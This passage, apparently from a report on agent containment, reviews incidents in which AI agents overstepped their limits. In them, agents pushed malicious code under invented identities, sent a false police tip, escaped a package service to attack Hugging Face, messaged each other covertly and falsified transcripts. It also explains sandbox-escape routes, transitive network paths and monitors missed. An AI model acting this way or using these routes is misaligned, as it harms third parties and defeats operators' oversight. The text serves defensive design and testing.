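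In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Agents also sent harmful files to real people and planted instructions meant for other AI systems. AISI found no real-world harm from these actions, and no agent tried to break out of the test environment.

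| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The table does not establish a failure rate of 21% for Mythos 5, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and other material online that later agents found and reused. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope. Near-impossible tasks may make a model more likely to go outside that scope, though AISI notes that some agents did so even when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly.

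AISI had not told the agents to avoid contacting or deceiving people outside the test, so the incident provides little evidence about whether agents obey such instructions. AISI explains that the instructions had not clearly seemed necessary for models whose training already covers acceptable behaviour. The incident does show that an operator can't rely on that training to supply limits the operator hasn't stated, at least for a difficult task with the usual filters off. It remains unclear how far the agents understood that the people were real.

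In the terms of the invoice example, the agents had privilege beyond their scope. Their job needed only downloads, but they had general internet access, and no technical barrier limited them to downloading. The damage stayed small because a maintainer and a member of the public were careful with unfamiliar code. AISI concluded that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries" and has begun building finer network controls for these exercises.

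### Restrictions that Claude worked around

The AISI agents were attempting a cyberattack, but Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers more ordinary work. The company reported that its Claude models had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in their own web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

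Most of these cases were forms of what Anthropic calls "persistence". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the company as saying that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it cannot complete a task as given. This resembles the uninvited escalation in the tool experiment, where agents often followed a failed call with a more powerful one.

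In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, had to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. On 18 July, the model reached a page about an unsolved murder and sent the police an invented tip about seeing somebody near the scene. The website marked it as spam, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

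The model arguably disobeyed, since a false tip to a murder inquiry is destructive. Either way, the operator had written a list of prohibitions, and Saltzer and Schroeder warned in 1975 that an omission from such a list tends to go unnoticed. An allowlist instruction, such as "read pages and follow links, and do nothing else", would have prohibited the tip even if nobody had thought of police forms. A browsing tool that could not submit forms would have prevented it even if the model had ignored the instruction.

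Limits belong in the software around the model, but they can fail there too. In the cases involving the web-fetching tool, Claude got past limits of this kind. Like Anderson's reference monitor, such a limit works only if it covers every route.

Anthropic chose which cases to publish and gave no count of the tasks in which nothing went wrong, so its report can't establish how often Claude behaves this way. It is better evidence of how Claude oversteps in routine work. Anthropic is changing its training, but it did not wait for the results before cutting live web access for internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

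### Changing what the agent knows

To learn whether different instructions would have prevented an incident, someone has to replay it with only the instructions changed. Anthropic did something close to this in a September 2026 assessment of four earlier incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during cyber exercises.

The instructions in those exercises were poor limits for two reasons. None of them specified which systems were in scope, and all of them stated that the agent had no internet access, when an error in the set-up had left the connection open. This false statement gave the models a reason, or perhaps an excuse, to treat real companies as part of a simulation.

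Anthropic's researchers restarted the recorded runs from chosen points, edited the evidence in front of the model and observed what it did next. The results differed by model:

- Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that it was in scope because it was reachable and shared a name with the fictional target. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.
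- Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated. Stronger hints that they were real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

For Opus 4.7, a clear statement of scope might well have prevented the attack. The Mythos 5 result is less encouraging, but the edits there concerned whether the target was real, not whether the attack was allowed.

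Anthropic also built new simulations based on these incidents and on others, including the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One simulation has a stated scope that contains no solution, so an agent has to overstep or give up. In the replication of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved this way about 30% of the time.

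These rates come from scenarios designed to tempt the model, so they do not predict behaviour in an office. The newer models also took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Even so, an operator could not accept a limit that fails in three out of ten hard cases when a failure could lead to an attack on another company. Anthropic believes that the original incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended.

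### What only instructions can express

Access rules specify operations, resources and amounts, but many of an operator's intentions cannot be expressed in those terms. Suppose an agent answers customers' complaints. The operator wants it to read a customer's order history if the complaint is about an order, but not if it is about the company's website. Reading the history requires the same permission in either case. The operator can state the distinction in one sentence of the agent's instructions, while a database rule could apply it only after the complaint had been classified.

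The AISI exercise had a similar difficulty. Downloading a program and proposing a change to somebody's project can happen on the same code-sharing site, and even on the same page. The instruction "You may download tools but must not contact anyone" is easy to write, but a gateway that enforces it must distinguish the site's read-only functions from those that post.

Official advice supports giving agents instructions, but evidently not as a substitute for barriers. The US Key Practices call for both clear instructions about scope and barriers that can withstand an agent looking for weaknesses. Anthropic argues that secure infrastructure is only one layer and that Claude should behave well when the other layers fail. In the four incidents, the network barrier failed, and the only remaining limit was the model's own conduct.

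Written instructions also help investigators of a control incident tell whether the agent filled a gap in its instructions or ignored them. If the operator's policy was only implicit, investigators have to argue about what the operator meant. The Philadelphia tip came mainly from a gap in the instructions, which a better sentence would close, but an agent that ignores a clear sentence needs a different remedy.

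The instruction does not have to work every time to provide these benefits. If it prevents nine out of ten attempts, the barrier has fewer to stop, and the agent wastes less time on calls that the barrier would refuse.

### Limits inside the model

Developers can also try to change the model, so that the limit does not depend on what each operator remembers to write. The privilege training by Yang and colleagues, for example, changes what the model tends to do but does not prevent it from doing otherwise.

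Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, go further and propose what they call least-privilege language models. They define privilege as the computation a model can reach while it processes a request. Lowering the privilege makes the model less capable for that request, and raising it restores the original capability. Their main concern is that a model trained to refuse still keeps dangerous knowledge, for example about biological weapons. Filtering the model's answers also leaves that knowledge in place, and a persistent user may eventually extract it.

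The system has three parts. A monitor gathers signals about the request, such as its text and the user's role. An allocator uses these signals to choose a privilege setting, g. An enforcer applies the setting inside the model. The allocator is designed to keep the average setting as low as possible while keeping average performance above a chosen target.

The enforcer works on the matrices, grids of numbers, by which a model multiplies its data at each layer. It replaces a matrix W with the product of two others, B and A, and uses only their first g parts:

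W(g) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + B_gA_g

Here Bᵢ is the i-th column of B and Aᵢ is the i-th row of A. Suppose a tiny layer has one part that triples the first input number and another that passes on the second unchanged. At g = 2, the input (2, 5) gives (6, 5). At g = 1, it gives (6, 0), and the second number is zero for every input, so no prompt can restore what the setting has removed from that layer. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, and simply cutting down a model's matrices might make it work badly, so Rauba and colleagues train the model at both full privilege and a randomly chosen lower setting in every step.

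They report that the setting gives a usable trade-off between privilege and performance and can suppress chosen capabilities with limited damage to others. That makes the proposal promising for restricting knowledge that a user does not need, but much less suited to the limits in the procurement example. Paying a supplier $50 takes almost the same computation as paying $50,000, and writing to a colleague takes almost the same computation as writing to a stranger. No setting of g could remove one ability and leave the other, because the difference lies in the company's rules, not in the model's skills.

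External enforcement has the opposite strengths. A payment gateway can compare an amount with a limit exactly, but it can't stop a model from explaining something dangerous in a text answer, because the answer involves no payment or other controlled action. The two could work together for an invoice agent. The gateway would limit it to approved payments, and a low privilege setting might make it less able to write an attack on the gateway.

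A requirement would need to address two problems with the allocator. It minimises an average, so a few dangerous requests could receive a high setting with little effect on that average, but a security limit has to hold on every request. If the allocator reads the prompt, hostile text might also influence its choice. An operator could avoid both problems by fixing the setting in advance for each type of task.

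### Comparing instructions with enforcement

The four methods differ in what they change, and therefore in what a tester can establish.

| Method | What it changes | What can defeat it | What a tester can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the agent tries to do in this task | Gaps in the wording, hostile text, an obstacle that the agent works around | That the words are there, and how often the agent follows them |
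| Training | What the agent tends to do in any task | Situations unlike the training | How often the agent complies |
| Reduced computation | What the model is able to work out | A setting that is too high, or a capability that survives it | Which setting applied, and how well the model performs at it |
| A rule at the tool or network | Which actions can take effect | A route around the rule, or a permitted action with a wrong purpose | Whether requests on each side of the limit get the right answer |

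For the first two methods, the tester can only estimate a rate of violations, and showing that the rate is low takes many runs. Showing that an agent breaks an instruction in fewer than one task in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent runs without a violation, by the same arithmetic as for trust scores. The tester also has to repeat the runs when the operator changes the model.

Some external checks also have error rates, because they use AI to judge an action. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This counts as enforcement because the agent cannot proceed just because it disagrees, but its reliability depends on which attempts the classifier detects.

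It also depends on what the classifier reads. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the earlier incidents, the live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. Separate monitors that reviewed the models' written reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 case because, based on that reasoning, they treated the environment as simulated. A monitor that accepts the agent's explanation has the same weakness as an instruction, because both rely on the agent being right about its situation. It is safer to check the destination, the amount or the operation, which the agent's reasoning cannot alter.

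An operator who wants both kinds of protection should write them as separate clauses. For the agent that summarises invoices, they could read:

1. The operator MUST state in the agent's instructions which folder and month the task covers, and that the agent may only read and summarise.
2. The operator MUST instruct the agent to stop and report when a tool refuses a request.
3. The agent MUST attempt a forbidden action in fewer than one in 1,000 tasks of an agreed test set.
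4. The mail gateway MUST refuse each request from the agent to send, delete or forward a message.

A tester checks the first two clauses by reading, the third with about 3,000 runs without a violation, and the fourth with a few requests. Only the fourth prevents an invoice from leaving by email, so an agent that met only the first three could still forward a confidential invoice to a stranger later.

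The second clause deals with the persistence that Anthropic described. An agent that treats a refusal by the gateway as a problem to solve may start looking for another way out. The gateway cannot make the model stop trying, but it can suspend the agent's access after repeated refusals.

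## What must a containment requirement cover?

Suspending an agent's access works only if every route out passes through something the operator controls. A containment requirement must therefore cover each boundary around the agent: the machine that runs its code, the files and networks it can reach, its credentials, its contact with other agents, what it leaves behind, and the means of stopping it.

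Two official documents from late 2026 deal with these boundaries. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) is for organisations that test how well AI can attack or defend computer systems. It concentrates on risky tests, where agents can run code or use credentials and networks, or where testers have switched off a model's own safeguards. It warns against relying only on prompts or those safeguards. It does not cover agents in everyday use, so a company with an invoice agent would have to adapt it. The voluntary Key Practices from NIST, NSA and CISA contains several clauses on isolation, shutdown and recovery.

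Both appeared after the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That incident tested nearly every boundary in the list.

### How OpenAI's agents got out

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Each agent worked in its own sandbox with no direct internet connection and without the filters that OpenAI uses in its products. The agents could install software from a package service that OpenAI hosted on its network. The service had internet access to fetch packages.

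OpenAI's technical report gives this sequence:

- 12–26 May: During training, agents start leaving one another messages in the package service and later reach the internet through it.
- 26 June: Agents in an ExploitGym run gain administrator control of the service.
- 27 June: A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to the evaluation but advise that the run need not stop.
- 4–7 July: The agents' heavy use makes the service crash. OpenAI revokes credentials, blocks the weaknesses it has found and resumes its cyber evaluations.
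- 8 July: Agents are again exchanging messages and reaching the internet through the package service.
- 11–13 July: Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.
- 19–20 July: Another alert leads OpenAI to stop the evaluation. It discovers that agents have also taken over part of its own research infrastructure, and connects them to the Hugging Face attack.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team had seen some of the messages and internet access in late May. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the messages were.

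In METR's account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. These counts are approximate because the investigators spent six days at OpenAI, lacked data on some activity, and relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to read some 1,300 very long transcripts.

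The two accounts differ somewhat on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. The difference matters for training, but a containment barrier has to stop the agents in either case.

Security agencies initially responded with general advice. On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) told organisations to isolate agents, widen their autonomy in stages and use overlapping controls. In August, Britain's NCSC called for sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls (Mascellino, 2026). OpenAI's agents already had sandboxes, so a requirement needs to specify the kind of sandbox and what it must withstand.

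### The machine that runs the code

Sandboxes differ mainly in how much they share with the host, the computer they run on. The most important shared part is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices. A program can open a file or use the network only through the kernel.

A container gives each program its own view of files and running processes, but every container on the host uses the same kernel. An agent that exploits a flaw in that kernel may be able to take over the host and every other container on it. A stronger sandbox puts a layer of software between the program and the host's kernel, which handles most requests itself and passes only a limited set to the kernel. A virtual machine goes further by running a separate kernel on simulated hardware, and a program called a hypervisor keeps the virtual machines apart. A micro-VM is a small virtual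 machine with few simulated devices, which makes it quick to start and leaves less to attack.

| Type of sandbox | What it shares with the host | What an agent would need in order to escape |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The kernel and the hardware | A flaw in the host's kernel, or careless settings |
| Sandbox with an added layer | The hardware and limited use of the kernel | A flaw in the layer, and usually another in the kernel |
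| Virtual machine or micro-VM | The hardware and the hypervisor | A flaw in the hypervisor or a simulated device |
| Separate computer | Only what the operator connects to it | A flaw in a connected service |

*Zero-Trust Agent Sandbox Validation* (2026), from the software testers' newsletter Daily AI in Testing Briefing, advises against running highly untrusted agent-written code in containers that share a kernel. An incident at OpenAI supports this advice. On 19 July, agents used a recently published kernel flaw to escape a container and take control of the machine it ran on. OpenAI has since required micro-VMs for all work in the research environment where this happened.

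Better sandboxes alone would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt. The agent then got out through the package service, which it had permission to use. A micro-VM makes the host harder to take over, but it doesn't close a connection that the operator deliberately left open.

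A precise requirement would name the type of sandbox and set a deadline for applying kernel fixes. For example, it could state that the platform MUST run each agent's code in a virtual machine with its own kernel, and MUST stop using any host that still lacks a kernel fix 72 hours after the fix is released. A tester can check which kernel each sandbox uses, place a marker file on the host and try to read it from inside the sandbox, and present an out-of-date host to see whether the platform rejects it.

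None of these tests can rule out an undiscovered flaw. The tester should therefore also assume that the sandbox has failed, take full control of the virtual machine, and check whether the next barrier holds. OpenAI's network control would have passed the simplest version of this test, which tries a direct connection to the internet, but failed a version that included the package service.

### Files and records

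For files, the requirement should state which folders the agent may read, which it may change and how much it may store. An invoice agent might be allowed to read one folder and write up to 100 megabytes to another. The tester puts a marker in every other folder that matters, including the host's credential store and another agent's workspace, and tries to read, change and delete each marker from inside the sandbox.

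Records of the agent's actions need special protection. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified small parts to make it appear that they had run a different command. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that reach its graders and monitors. These findings may concern different records, but they show why the requirement has to specify where the log comes from. If software inside the sandbox writes the log, an agent that controls the sandbox can change it. A tester can check for this by running a known series of commands, altering the record from inside the sandbox, and comparing it with a log that the platform keeps outside.

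### The network

An allowlist works best when the agent has no other way to connect. A typical arrangement has five steps:

1. The platform gives the sandbox a route to a gateway and to nothing else, so a program that tries to avoid the gateway cannot connect.
2. The agent's program asks the gateway for a particular site.
3. The gateway checks the site against the allowlist and refuses it if it is missing.
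4. If the site is on the list, the gateway makes the connection itself and passes the data back.
5. The gateway records the request, and a monitor looks for signs of trouble, such as unusually large uploads.

A list of allowed site names can be too broad, because it lets an agent post to a code-sharing site as well as download from it. To allow only downloads, the gateway has to see each operation, which encryption normally hides. The operator can have the gateway decrypt and re-encrypt each request, or provide a separate service that offers only downloads.

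A list can also be too short to show the real danger. Suppose it contains only the package service, and that service can contact any site on the internet. The possible path is then:

sandbox → package service → internet

If an agent gains control of the package service, it can reach the rest of the internet through its one permitted connection. OpenAI calls such paths transitive and concludes that blocking direct internet access was insufficient. Its new rules forbid both direct and transitive internet access for high-risk work. If a high-risk task needs web content, it may use only a service that provides cached copies.

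The requirement therefore must cover every service on the allowlist, every service those can reach, and so on to the end of each path. One way to break the path above is to disconnect the package service from the internet and have a separate system, which agents cannot reach, copy approved packages into it. A tester would then take administrator control of the package service and try to contact an outside address from it. Daily AI in Testing Briefing suggests a related test: planting a fake secret and trying to expose it through one of the permitted services.

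### Credentials

*Securing AI testing environments* tells operators to limit permissions and use short-lived credentials that they can revoke quickly. The advice is sound, but a requirement needs figures for "short-lived" and "quickly". It might state that each run must have its own credential, which is valid for one service and stops working within 30 seconds of the run's end. To test this, the tester copies the credential, ends the run and tries to use the copy 31 seconds later. A second test revokes one run's credential and confirms that the other runs continue.

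OpenAI's environment would have failed the second test, because many runs shared one credential for the package service. Sharing makes it harder to trace an action to a single agent, and revoking the credential interrupts everything that uses it. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new work after the outage in early July.

Some credentials lie outside the operator's control. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face with login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed on the public internet. OpenAI could not have made those details expire, so only a network barrier could have kept its agents from finding and using them. An agent may also find the secret key a service uses to create credentials. A short expiry then gives little protection, because the agent can create new credentials. The requirement should include storing such keys where neither the agent nor the services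 it uses can read them.

### Contact between agents

OpenAI meant most of its agents to work separately, and clause 1.2 of the Key Practices calls for limiting communication "to intended channels". The package service was not an intended channel, but any agent could use it to leave text where others would see it. Wijk and colleagues note that agents needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages to do this, and that the service doesn't appear to be designed to prevent its users from communicating. OpenAI's repairs in early July wiped the existing messages, but within days agents found another way to leave text in the same service.

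As with Lampson's confined program, nobody can list every feature of a complicated service that might carry a message, so a requirement is easier to test if it limits what agents share. For example, the platform MUST give each run its own copy of every service that can store or display anything the run sends.

Among 1,200 agents there are 719,400 possible pairs, far too many to test separately. But agents in different sandboxes can communicate only through something they share, so the tester can investigate each shared component instead. If the platform has six, that means six investigations. In each one, a program in one sandbox tries to leave a marker in every way the component allows, and a program in another looks for it.

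Separate copies still leave faint signals, such as changes in the speed of a shared processor, but sending 70,000 messages and files through them would be much harder. An operator might accept that remaining risk, as Lampson proposed, and limit how fast information can leak.

### What an agent leaves behind

An agent can affect later work after its process ends, because it may have created an account, saved a file or scheduled a program to run the next day. On the night OpenAI responded, its staff removed 22 administrator accounts created by models and disabled 311 storage areas that the models had used for messages.

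The most serious leftovers from the earlier attacks were keys. On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found key material and attack code in a part of the package service that anyone on the network could read. They used these to make themselves administrators again without having to repeat the first group's work. AISI's agents had similarly reused accounts that earlier agents left online.

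Under clause 1.4 of the Key Practices, operators should identify, map and restrict the ways an agent could persist. The clause singles out copies of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and "unmonitored model inference" (running a model where nobody is watching). An agent with either could keep working after the operator had shut down every official copy.

One possible requirement for an ordinary run is that the platform MUST destroy the virtual machine, its disk and its credentials within five minutes of the end, and MUST restore every shared service to its earlier state. To test this, the tester makes one run leave behind an account, a file, a scheduled job and a running program in as many places as it can reach, then searches for all four from a new run. The operator should keep its logs and a sealed copy of the disk if investigators may need them, because cleanup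 can destroy evidence.

### Stopping the agents

A containment requirement should set a time limit for shutdown and list everything that has to stop, including any queue that launches new agents as well as the processes of agents already running. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched more sets of agents on 10 and 11 July, and that many of these also joined the message board. If a stop command had ended the current agents but left the launch queue running, new agents would soon have replaced them.

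An operator could write: "Within 60 seconds of a stop command, the platform MUST end every process in the evaluation, block its network connections, refuse its credentials and cancel its waiting runs." To test this, engineers would start several hundred harmless programs, including some that start other programs and some that ignore a normal request to exit. They would then issue the stop command and record the time of the last action. The requirement must also specify whether agents may continue without monitoring. It is safer for them to stop, and engineers should check what happens by disconnecting the monitor during a run.

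A shutdown requirement also needs an inventory of model copies, because an operator can't promise to stop every copy within a minute unless it knows where they all are. OpenAI's full shutdown took more than a week. It blocked the evaluation on 20 July and reported that all work with the affected family of models was shut down by 23 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model involved, and on 29 July it shut down one more version that it had since identified.

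The alert of 27 June failed for a different reason. Staff saw the activity and decided that the evaluation could continue, so a faster stop button would not have helped. Clause 1.6 of the Key Practices addresses this by calling for a policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios, with automatic enforcement. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding worrying activity. If the teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

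That rule is testable and makes stopping the default, but it still allows about an hour between detection and a pause. Over the five days that Wijk and colleagues studied, the agents sent an average of more than 500 messages and files an hour. OpenAI concludes that safeguards must work as fast as the agents do. Software should therefore cut the connection immediately when an agent crosses a clear boundary, such as reaching an address outside the allowlist. People should then decide whether to restore it.

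### Starting again

The seventh Key Practice is to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. OpenAI's decision to restart on 7 July shows why both steps matter. Its staff had found and blocked weaknesses but left the package service connected to both the agents and the internet. OpenAI would have passed a restart test that checked only whether the known weaknesses were blocked, but a day later agents were using a different weakness in the same service.

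After 20 July, OpenAI at first denied all outbound connections and later removed the package service from the environment altogether. A restart requirement can ask for similar evidence:

1. The operator MUST replace every secret that the agents could have read.
2. The operator MUST rebuild every system that the agents could have changed.
3. A tester MUST repeat all the containment tests, including those for boundaries that appeared to hold.
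4. For each route that agents used to escape, the operator MUST remove the route or add a second barrier that doesn't depend on the repaired component.

The first two clauses cover what agents could have done, since logs may not show everything they did. Meeting them can mean rebuilding systems that were never compromised, which is expensive, but the keys that reappeared on 19 July show the risk of doing less.

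### Which official clauses could a tester use?

The Key Practices did not exist in July, but their clauses cover most of what went wrong. Following them would not necessarily have prevented those failures, because several of the clauses leave the decisive details to the operator.

| Clause | Could a tester fail an operator on the wording? | Related failure in July |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 Single-use infrastructure and intended channels only | Not reliably, because both apply "where possible" | Supposedly isolated agents exchanged messages |
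| 1.4 Identify, map and restrict ways to persist | Partly: a missing map is a clear failure, but the clause sets no level of restriction | Agents reused keys that others had left |
| 1.5 Limited network access through a monitored gateway | Yes for the gateway; not reliably for the allowlist, which applies "where possible" | Agents reached the internet through the package service |
| 1.7 Mechanisms to block, contain or terminate agents rapidly | Yes if no mechanism exists or it doesn't work; no if it is merely slow | Some copies of the models kept running for days |
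| 1.8 Controls that expect agents to find weaknesses | No, because it describes an assumption for designers | Agents found unknown flaws in the package service |
| Practice 7 Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Yes if the operator restarts without verifying anything | Agents escaped again a day after the restart |

An organisation can keep "where possible" and make the clause testable, as with a SHOULD, by requiring a record of each exception. The operator would write the record before the run, giving an expiry date and naming the barrier that replaces the missing one. The tester would fail any shared service or open connection without such a record. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to explain in advance why many agents needed to share one package service and what would prevent them from communicating through it.

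The Australian advice varies in the same way. An organisation that has never tested its emergency shutdown has clearly not followed the instruction to test it, but a tester could not fail an organisation for revoking credentials slowly.

### What tight isolation costs

Operators leave connections open because agents need them. OpenAI provided packages because many tasks require software, and allowed web access for some work. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute gave agents internet access in its own cyber evaluation to match the tools a real attacker would have. If an agent fails a test in a sealed environment, the tester may not know whether it lacks the skill or only lacked a program that any attacker could download. Underestimating a model is a safety problem because developers use the results to decide which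 safeguards the model needs.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after its agents acted against real people. It resumed most evaluation work around the end of September, after tightening internet controls, adding live monitoring and reconsidering how it designs the tests. The pause left AISI, a government body, unable to run some of its most important tests for weeks.

The same conflict applies to the safeguards around a model. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task by more than 99%. But the evaluation was meant to measure what the models could do without such restraints. When testers remove safeguards to get a more accurate result, the external barriers have to stop attacks that those safeguards would have prevented.

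Isolation can also encourage escape attempts if it makes the task impossible. In May, OpenAI gave an agent without internet access a spreadsheet task that depended on files stored online. The agent kept looking for a solution and eventually tried to use the package service to reach the internet. During the July incident, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those made up 22% of the total, so agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as any other. The pattern is strong, though some of the unsolved tasks may have been very difficult rather than impossible.

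A containment requirement should include a check of the task before each run. The operator confirms that the sandbox contains every file and program the task needs, and gives the agent an accepted way to report that it can't continue. These steps take little effort, and they also improve the test, because an impossible task is a poor measure of the agent's skill.

Stronger sandboxes use more computing resources. If each micro-VM needed 100 megabytes more memory than a container, running 20,000 at once would take two extra terabytes. That may be a small expense compared with the cost of running the models, but it could be prohibitive for a small company with one old server.

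Agents in ordinary use need some connections, so the strength of containment should depend on what the agent could do if it tried to escape. OpenAI now takes this approach by reserving its strictest network rules for high-risk work. A weak model that reads one folder of invoices may need only a container and a short allowlist, but a model that can discover new software flaws needs much stronger containment for the same task.

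### Why an old result may not hold

In early May, the OpenAI agent with the spreadsheet task failed to reach the internet through the package service, but other agents succeeded within three weeks. A tester who saw only the first attempt might have approved the barrier.

Better models are only part of the explanation. Thousands of agents also made attempts and shared what they learned, and in July OpenAI let some of them reason for far longer than its products allow. An operator has to consider these factors together, because a new model often comes with a larger budget and more copies running at once.

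Some test results become outdated sooner than others. "The gateway refused an address outside the allowlist" should stay true when the operator changes the model, because it describes how the gateway handles ordinary requests, but only if nobody can take over the gateway. A result such as "No agent escaped in 500 attempts" depends on the agent tested as well as the barrier. If the next model can find flaws that the last one could not, the old result is little evidence that the barrier will contain it.

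A containment requirement can specify when each attack-test result expires. The operator MUST repeat the tests before it runs a more capable model, raises the limit on reasoning or connects a new service. The record of each test should state the attacking model, its time and computing budget, and how many copies worked together, so that a later reader can tell whether the new agent exceeds what the barrier was tested against.

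Independent barriers also help against flaws that no test has found. Suppose each of two barriers fails against 1% of serious attacks. If the failures are unrelated, both fail against 0.01%. If both barriers depend on the same component, one flaw may defeat them together, and the figure stays close to 1%. In July, OpenAI's ban on messages between agents and its ban on internet access both depended on the package service, so agents could break both by misusing that one program.

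A developer testing its most capable model may have no stronger model to attack the barrier first, but it can give human testers other advantages. With the network map, the source code and administrator access to each supporting service, they can look for paths through the barrier that an agent would have to find without that help. The developer should close any path they find before the run, even if the model seems unlikely to find it.

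## When should a human approve, and who may widen an agent's scope?

Containment limits are set before an agent starts work, but the access it needs can change during the job. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where programmers keep and share code in repositories. One common type of token lets the assistant use about 40 tools, 16 of which can change something, in every repository its user can reach. Summarising the open issues in one repository requires only two read-only tools. In a reported attack, text planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them.

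A token limited to reading one repository would have stopped that attack. But the user might next ask the assistant to fix a broken build, and with that token the assistant could find the fault but not save the fix. After a few such interruptions, many users will approve whatever access lets the work continue, and that access tends to remain in place. The paper cites an analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of the permissions they held.

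Operators therefore need a way to widen access that doesn't stop the work every few minutes and doesn't leave the decision to the agent.

### Decisions the agent may not make

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want system designers or operators to decide when an action needs human approval. Otherwise, a mistaken or hijacked agent could classify its own action as routine. The agencies also tell organisations to prohibit agents from changing their own privileges. Any authority an agent delegates should have an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants.

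A tester can check these rules by using the agent's own credential to try to add a permission to the agent's account, approve the agent's own request, and edit the list of actions that need approval. The tester should also try indirect routes, such as creating a second agent with wider access or changing the agent's settings file. All of these attempts should fail. The agent may still ask for more access, as long as a person or separate software decides whether to grant it.

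The agencies want a person to review or approve system resets, the deletion of critical records, and connections out of the network. Requests to delete logs should wait in quarantine until a person has reviewed them.

### What an approval requirement has to fix

The requirement "Large payments need human approval" leaves most of the design undecided. Suppose the procurement company lets its agent make payments between $5,000 and $10,000 (invented figures) if a member of the finance staff approves.

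| What to fix | Possible clause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Which actions trigger it | The gateway MUST hold each payment above $5,000 for approval and refuse each payment above $10,000 | Request $5,000.01 and check that no money moves |
| What the reviewer sees | The approval screen MUST take the supplier, account, amount and order from the payment request and the company's records | Have the agent describe a $9,000 payment as $90 |
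| What the approval covers | The gateway MUST refuse a payment that differs from the approved one, and any second use of an approval | Change the account number after approval |
| When it expires | The gateway MUST refuse an approval more than 30 minutes old | Submit the payment after 31 minutes |
| What happens without an answer | After four hours, the gateway MUST refuse the payment and notify the purchasing team | Leave a request unanswered |

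OWASP's AISVS draft has similar rules on exact details, single use and expiry, but leaves the content of the approval screen largely to the organisation. That content deserves more attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it analysed. In 80 of them, users had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the approval request gave too little information, because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. A better screen would state the effect, such as "deletes 214 files that have no backup". Software outside the agent should work out that effect.

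When nobody answers an approval request, treating it as refused is usually safe. But an agent that stops halfway through moving a database could leave it unusable, so a person should approve the whole sequence of steps before work like that begins.

### How carefully people read requests

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone doesn't prove users are careless, because if one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Measuring care requires showing people dangerous requests and counting how many they refuse.

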